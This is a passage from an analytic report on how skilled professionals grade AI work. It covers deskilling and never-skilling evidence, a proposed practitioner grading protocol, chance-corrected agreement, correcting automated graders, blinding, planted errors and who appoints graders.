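Recognising a bad report usually takes less skill than writing a good one, so a retired accountant might still judge others' work well long after becoming slow at doing it. Casner and colleagues' experiment partly tests this idea, because they also introduced three instrument faults for each pilot without warning and switched off the system that normally reports such faults.

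| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Heading indicator off | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Airspeed readings false | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults but diagnosed only 37. Noticing a fault didn't always prevent flying errors. With the faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

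If graders lose their skills in the same order, they may still be able to tell which of two reports is worse when they can no longer explain why. They would then be more useful for pairwise comparisons than for writing rubrics. But a faulty instrument is easier to notice than a clause missing from a contract, so the pilots' success may not carry over to documents. Noticing is also a large part of colonoscopy, so if the Polish doctors did lose a skill, it was one that evaluators need.

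None of these studies followed displaced experts who grade AI, or compared how fast the same people lost the ability to do a job and the ability to judge how well it was done. Grading could slow the loss, because graders keep reading work from their field. But a lawyer who only grades memos no longer finds out what happens when a client acts on one, and may lose the feedback that keeps judgement accurate.

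### Experiments on learning with AI

Recent experiments have mostly tested learners over short periods. The one closest to evaluation is Shen and Tamkin's 2026 study of 52 novice software engineers. *Brainrot* reports that those with AI help were worse at reading code and finding bugs, especially if they used the AI passively. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI that gave answers on request. Those who had used the AI did worse and gave up more quickly once they had to work alone.

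*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant harm from access to AI. Among participants who had an AI assistant but no added feedback or reward, fewer than 40 per cent ever asked it for a complete answer. Across the experiment, participants who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the later test. Feedback that made participants think about how they were working reduced these requests and raised test scores, while a reward did neither.

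*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, similarly found that how much people reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help. In both experiments, people who were struggling may have asked for more help, so asking may not have caused the poor results.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against reading such results as lasting skill loss. Suppose three groups can each judge 65 per cent of claims correctly. One then practises fact-checking with AI, another practises without it, and the third doesn't practise. A month later, on new claims and without AI, they score 70, 76 and 66 per cent respectively. The AI group has learned less than it would have by practising without AI, but it hasn't lost any skill.

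Few studies make all these comparisons. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues that tested people on new claims straight after they had used AI. Their accuracy declined from week to week, but the study had no group that never used AI, so the researchers couldn't tell whether AI caused the decline. Experts might also lose less skill than novices because they have practised for much longer.

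### Where future graders will come from

These experiments may be more relevant to the next generation of evaluators than to current experts. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people never acquire a skill because AI does the work that would have taught them. If AI takes over the first drafts and routine checks that junior staff used to do, fewer people will gain the experience needed to judge senior work.

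Using AI during training doesn't always have this effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. The study covered only six endoscopists. They all had training posts, whereas people whose junior jobs no longer exist can't learn on the job, with or without AI.

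*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over novices' routine tasks. Each person spends one period as a novice and the next as an expert. Novices meet experts at random, do routine tasks for them, and learn by watching them. They then become experts with the skill of the best expert they met or the skill from their own new idea, whichever is higher. When machines do the routine tasks, novices meet fewer experts, so less tacit knowledge reaches the next generation.

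In the model, employers automate more junior work than is good for society. Novices pay for their training by accepting low wages, but they have no savings to pay more. The experts who employ them save money by automating, while much of the harm falls on later generations.

Ide estimates the resulting fall in annual growth of output per person, in percentage points, as

fall in growth = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

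Here g is the growth rate before automation (2 per cent), a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, and x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65 per cent). θ describes how widely experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years). Ide combines the results with other economists' forecasts of the immediate gain from AI:

| Entry-level tasks automated | Immediate gain in output | Fall in annual growth | Time until the gain is gone | Output in 2100, compared with no AI |
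|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71% | 0.05 points | Within 15 years | 2.72% lower |
| 30% | 7% | 0.35 points | Within 20 years | 14.15% lower |

Ide calls this an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every entry-level task teaches something, that AI only replaces novices and never makes them more productive, and that AI produces no new ideas. The last assumption looks especially weak now that AI is making discoveries in mathematics and science. But the automated shares come from forecasts made in 2024, and AI has improved quickly since. If AI automated 60 per cent of entry-level tasks, the same formula would give a fall of about 0.74 points.

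Ide also considers AI assistants that give experts knowledge they didn't pick up as novices. These could make up for part of the loss, but they also give novices less reason to learn. They would be a poor substitute for that learning in evaluation, because a grader who relies on AI for the missing knowledge can't check the AI independently.

Although the model estimates economic growth rather than the number of qualified graders, it suggests why a shortage of graders could go unnoticed for years. Ide cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found employment fell by about 13 per cent among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers' employment held steady or grew. GDPval's experts had an average of 14 years' experience, so a developer recruiting similar people today would barely notice that fall, and once it did, training new graders would take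 years.

Employers could preserve some junior work or replace it with simulations. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that simulation with deliberate practice can teach particular skills better than traditional clinical training, but they caution that simulations may not cover the full range of cases people meet at work. Someone also has to pay for the simulations, and an AI developer that trained junior lawyers to have good graders in 2040 would bear the whole cost, while its competitors could then hire the same people.

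## A proposed protocol for unbiased grading by practitioners

An employer deciding now whether to use an AI system can't wait for a new generation of graders. It has to rely on its current staff, who may be skilled but have a stake in the result. In *EnterpriseVal*, published in September, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose rules for getting usable grades from these employees. The three work at the bank Citigroup, the accounting firm Ernst & Young and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

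### The rules and how far anyone has tested them

Under the proposal, practitioners grade work from their own workflow, so credit analysts would grade credit memos. They see AI work and human work in random order, without being told which is which. At least two people grade each task, and a third settles disagreements. A measure counts towards the decision only if the graders' agreement, corrected for chance, reaches 0.6. Otherwise, the organisation rewrites the rubric and the graders start again. An AI system's assessment of its own work never counts.

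Many of the questions are narrow. For each sentence of a memo, the grader decides whether it makes a checkable claim and whether the permitted sources support that claim. Support from the grader's own knowledge doesn't count. As with marked translation errors, a colleague can check the verdict, which makes it harder for a biased grader to skew the results.

Managers set two pass marks for each measure before anyone sees the results. In the credit-memo case, a system failed if 10 per cent or more of its sentences made unsupported claims, and qualified for wide use if fewer than 5 per cent did. Between the two marks, the bank could use it with extra checks. The decision should rest on the unfavourable end of the margin of error, which requires a large sample. To distinguish between pass marks 5 points apart when the true rate is near 85 per cent, graders need to mark about 196 items (1.96²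 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05²).

Ali and colleagues tried parts of this protocol in three workflows at an unnamed global bank. In the credit memos, human graders found unsupported claims in 1.6 per cent of the better model's sentences. But the graders were not always blind to the source, and the bank recorded neither the sample sizes nor how often the graders agreed. The second workflow produced only estimates of time saved, and the bank had not finished grading the third. Writing the rules down was still useful, since it revealed that one workflow's designers had asked the model to score its own errors. The pilot can't show whether the rules reduce bias in the grades, because the bank did not fully apply the ones meant to reduce it.

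### Why raw agreement misleads

The proposal's floor of 0.6 refers to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the figure for MYCIN's graders:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each approve 90 per cent of items at random, for example, will agree 82 per cent of the time.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference correcting for chance agreement can make. In the study, 45 scientists judged individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each of 568 criticisms from the human reviews, two scientists separately judged whether it was correct. They agreed 84.7 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12.

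That kappa implies chance agreement of about 82.6 per cent, which two scientists would reach if each approved roughly nine criticisms in ten at random. The scientists agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than that. If both rejected the same share of criticisms, each rejected only about a fifth of those the other rejected. On the AI reviewers' criticisms, raw agreement was just 3 points higher, at 87.6 per cent, but kappa was 0.47.

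Kim and colleagues attribute the low kappa to a known paradox that arises when nearly all verdicts are the same, not to poor judgment by the scientists. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement for two possible verdicts as 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of approvals. With q at 0.9, that is 18 per cent instead of kappa's 82, and AC1 is 0.81. The same verdicts would therefore fail a floor of 0.6 on kappa but pass it on AC1.

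The better measure depends on what the grades are for. A low kappa is acceptable if a developer wants to know roughly what share of criticisms is sound, but it is a warning sign if the developer needs graders to pick out the few unsound ones.

A floor of 0.6 is also demanding for professional work. The specialists who graded MYCIN (about 0.18), HealthBench's physicians (about 0.36) and the professional translators in Läubli and colleagues' study (at most 0.32) would all have fallen short of it. Ali and colleagues would blame the rubrics. Clearer rubrics would probably have helped, but they might have meant dropping the questions that call for judgement.

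The minimum kappa also becomes harder to reach as AI improves, because faults become rarer. If two graders each flag 16 unsupported sentences out of 1,000, and eight of these are the same, they agree on 98.4 per cent of sentences but kappa is 0.49. An organisation could measure agreement on a separate sample with extra faults, so that a good system doesn't make its graders look unreliable.

### Correcting an automated grader with a small expert sample

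To save practitioners' time, the proposal has an automated grader score every output while they grade a random sample. A method called prediction-powered inference then combines the two:

corrected score = automated grader's mean on all outputs − (its mean on the sample − experts' mean on the sample)

Suppose the automated grader's scores average 0.80 on all outputs and 0.82 on the sample, while the experts' scores on the sample average 0.70. The grader scored the sample 0.12 too high, so the corrected average is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

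How precise this is depends on how often the automated grader and the experts disagree about individual outputs. For pass-or-fail grades, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

variance = p(1 − p) ÷ n + (d − b²) ÷ m

Here p is the share of outputs the automated grader passes, n is the number it grades alone, and m is the number the experts also grade. The automated grader and the experts disagree on a share d of outputs, and b is the difference between their averages. With 1,000 outputs, 50 expert grades and the averages above, the experts' grades alone give a margin of error of about 13 points. If the automated grader disagrees with the experts on 16 per cent of outputs, the correction narrows the margin to 11 points. If it disagrees on 34 per cent, roughly as GDPval's automated grader did, the margin widens to 16 points, and the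 developer would do better to ignore the automated grades.

A refined version of the method avoids most of this problem by giving less weight to automated scores that add little. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes this version and cites evidence that the basic correction can do poorly when experts have graded very few items. The paper's software requires at least 15 expert-graded items.

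None of this removes the experts' own bias, because the method corrects the automated grader towards whatever the experts said. Suppose a fair average for the sample would have been 0.75, and the experts scored 0.05 too low because they feared for their jobs. The corrected score should have been 0.80 − 0.07, or 0.73, but it comes out at 0.68, which is too low by the same 0.05. Grading more outputs doesn't help, and a larger sample from the same experts only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. Because a few dozen expert grades can now set the score for thousands of outputs, the choice of experts matters more.

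### What hiding the source can remove

Researchers can estimate the bias from knowing who or what produced the work by having people grade identical work and varying only the source label. The difference in grades is roughly the most bias that perfect blinding could remove.

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in emergency or internal medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but half of the experiment's conditions attributed them to an AI. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when it seemed to come from an AI, while the other physicians showed no significant difference. The label did not significantly change how often either group's final diagnosis was right, so the radiologists relied on the supposed AI just as much despite grading it more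 harshly.

The penalty didn't reappear in a follow-up, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. This time all the advice was correct, and the label moved neither group's ratings by more than 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. (The abstract says that physicians rated AI advice higher, but the results show no significant difference.)

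Results from programmers are also mixed. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review a piece of code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author 9 per cent less competent. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that the engineers' ratings of the code itself did not differ significantly, and that the penalty came from engineers who hadn't adopted AI.

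In Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the margin of error excludes a competence penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. Nearly all these engineers (97.8 per cent) used AI to write code themselves. Some may have overlooked the label, which was part of a short message beside the code. The engineers did rate the same code lower when it was attributed to a junior engineer, so a fair protocol should also hide the author's seniority.

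| Experiment | Graders | What they rated | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | Radiologists | Diagnostic advice | Lower ratings |
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | Other physicians | Diagnostic advice | Not significant |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023) | Both groups | Correct diagnostic advice | Not significant |
| Acar and colleagues | Engineers at a technology company | The code's author | 9% lower |
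| Acar and colleagues | Engineers at a technology company | The code | Not significant |
| Butler and colleagues | Microsoft engineers | The code and its author | Not significant |

Professionals' prejudice against AI work therefore seems modest and may fade as they get used to AI, so blinding may remove less bias than its supporters hope. But both programming experiments described a person who had used AI as a tool, and an AI that does the whole job might provoke a stronger reaction. Several of the Microsoft researchers work for a company that sells AI coding tools.

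More importantly, participants in these experiments weren't told that their jobs depended on the result. The radiologists may have rated AI advice lower because they feared for their jobs, because they had used poor AI tools, or out of pride. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the threat of job loss and measures how professionals' grades change, so the size of any bias from that threat is unknown.

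Blinding also fails if graders can recognise AI work. The evidence on whether they can varies by field. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies of this question, including one in which university lecturers correctly identified 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones, not much better than guessing. The evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* identified ChatGPT's answers without difficulty.

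Graders' guesses about who wrote an answer may affect their grades even when the guesses are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from experts' advice, but about 94 per cent of them preferred whichever they believed an expert had written. They may have been prejudiced, or they may have assumed that the better advice came from the expert. Because their guesses were no better than chance, any prejudice affected both kinds of advice about equally, and overall they preferred the AI's. A developer can easily check for this problem by asking graders to guess the source after they have finished grading.

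*What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) describes a way to keep graders from guessing which translations came from a machine. The researchers told professional translators that all the translations were machine-made, although people had produced some of them. They did this partly because many translators fear being replaced and might have graded suspected machine work more harshly. Any hostility then lowers the scores of human and machine work alike, so the comparison between them stays fair, but both scores may be too low to compare with a fixed pass mark. The method also requires deceiving the graders, and an employer could hardly use it twice on the same staff.

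Automated graders need blinding as well. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models compare literary passages under true and false authorship labels. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human-written, the AI models more strongly than the people.

### Planted errors

A label may also make graders more careful, which isn't a bias. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written. The reviewers spent longer looking at the parts labelled as AI-generated, up to 60 per cent longer when the code was complex. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't count how many the reviewers found, so the study doesn't show whether the extra attention made them more accurate.

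The catch rate is the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds. It matters even for honest graders. If the bank's graders caught only 70 per cent of unsupported sentences, the true rate of such sentences would be about 2.3 per cent, not the 1.6 per cent they reported. Ali and colleagues plan to measure the catch rate and predict it will be below 70 per cent for fluent drafts with citations and will fall as AI makes fewer errors.

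The 2021 X-ray experiment gives an idea of what to expect. Each physician received eight suggestions, two of which were deliberately wrong. About 28 per cent of radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, and almost as many accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17 per cent rejected both and 42 per cent accepted both. Gaube and colleagues conclude that some physicians are consistently more easily misled than others.

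But two errors per person are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50 per cent chance of catching each error, a quarter would catch both and a quarter would catch neither, which is close to the actual results. An employer that dismissed graders for missing two planted errors could be dismissing them for bad luck. Even with 20 errors, a measured catch rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 points. Planted errors are therefore better for judging a panel than for ranking its members.

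Planted errors can also expose graders who deliberately stay silent about mistakes, because a grader can't tell which errors the employer already knows about. They don't expose harshness, because a grader who wants the AI to fail can report every planted error and then invent objections to everything else. To catch this, a developer also has to plant sound work and count false alarms, as METR did with human-written changes in its code reviews. Both checks should appear in AI and human work, or graders may learn to recognise them.

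### Mixed panels, pay and disclosure

People without a stake in the job may be worse judges than the professionals, as the non-professionals in Toral and colleagues' translation study seem to have been. Averaging the two groups' scores to dilute bias would give a result somewhere in between, which might not be nearer the truth.

The radiologists were the only group that penalised the AI label, but they also rated wrong advice a full point below correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Replacing the radiologists with less specialised doctors would have removed some prejudice and much of the ability to tell good advice from bad. A better panel would include people with similar skills but different stakes, such as practising radiologists, recently retired ones and radiologists from hospitals that aren't considering the system. If these groups grade the same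 blinded work differently, self-interest becomes a more likely explanation, though differences in recent practice could also be a cause.

Paying graders for accuracy helps less than one might expect. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers scored 20 real profiles of other workers. Each profile showed how accurate the person had been on an earlier job and how much they had relied on AI. The scorers earned more for predicting results on the next job correctly, but they still marked down people who had relied on AI, even though they had experienced such judgements themselves. Blinded graders of documents might respond better to pay, since these scorers were rating people and could see who had used AI.

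Such pay also requires a correct answer to compare grades with, like the pentagon count in Sialkot, and a legal memo has no such answer. A developer could plant errors in the memo and pay graders for each one they find, provided it deducts something for false alarms so that graders don't earn more by objecting to everything.

Disclosure of interests is the easiest safeguard and probably the weakest if used alone. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high exaggerated more if this conflict was disclosed, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Graders may not behave like these advisers, but a developer still can't tell from a declaration how many points to add or subtract. Declarations are more useful for comparing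 groups, for example to check whether graders who have lost work to AI are harsher than colleagues who graded the same documents.

### Who appoints the graders

Even with these safeguards, someone must choose the graders, and a manager who wants the system can fill a panel with enthusiasts without breaking any blinding rule. In the EnterpriseVal proposal, the business owner, the model's owner, the risk department and the evaluation lead meet to set the pass marks. The practitioners who do the grading are not included, although the result may decide what happens to their jobs.

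The Scandinavian UTOPIA project gave workers a larger role. From 1981 to 1985, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark worked on computer tools for laying out newspaper pages. In earlier projects, unions had found that they could do little more than object to systems employers had already chosen, so the union and researchers set out to design an alternative. Before the software existed, typographers tried out page layout on mock-ups made of materials such as paper and cardboard, and the researchers changed the design when a step didn't work. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* later tested a system that drew on the results.

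The typographers had good reason to be candid about faults because they were helping to build a tool that they would use and that was meant to preserve their skills. This approach deals with the displacement conflict by changing what the evaluator stands to lose, rather than by hiding the source. But the project didn't test whether workers chosen by a union judge more accurately. It also couldn't protect the trade for long, as desktop publishing soon let other newspaper staff lay out pages. And the approach offers little to workers whose employer wants a system that does the whole job.

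German law gives employees a more limited role, but it doesn't depend on a special project. Employees in many German workplaces elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and consultation. Since June 2021, a works council that must assess the introduction or use of AI no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides still have to agree on the person and the cost.

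The expert advises the works council and doesn't grade the AI for the employer, but could still check how the employer drew its sample, whether the graders were blind, and how many planted errors they missed. The council can't necessarily stop a system it dislikes. It has a stronger say over technology that can monitor employees, but in January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to make a company block ChatGPT, partly because staff used it through their own accounts, where the employer couldn't see what they did. Freelance graders usually have no works council.

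An employer and a works council could also share the appointment of EnterpriseVal's two graders and adjudicator. As is common in arbitration, each side would name one grader, and the two sides would agree on the adjudicator. A fault that both graders reported would be hard to dismiss as self-interest. However, the two would probably disagree more often than graders picked by one side, and their kappa might fall below 0.6 even with a clear rubric. Rewriting the rubric, as the proposal recommends, would then be the wrong remedy, because the disagreement would come from the graders' differing interests rather than from unclear wording.
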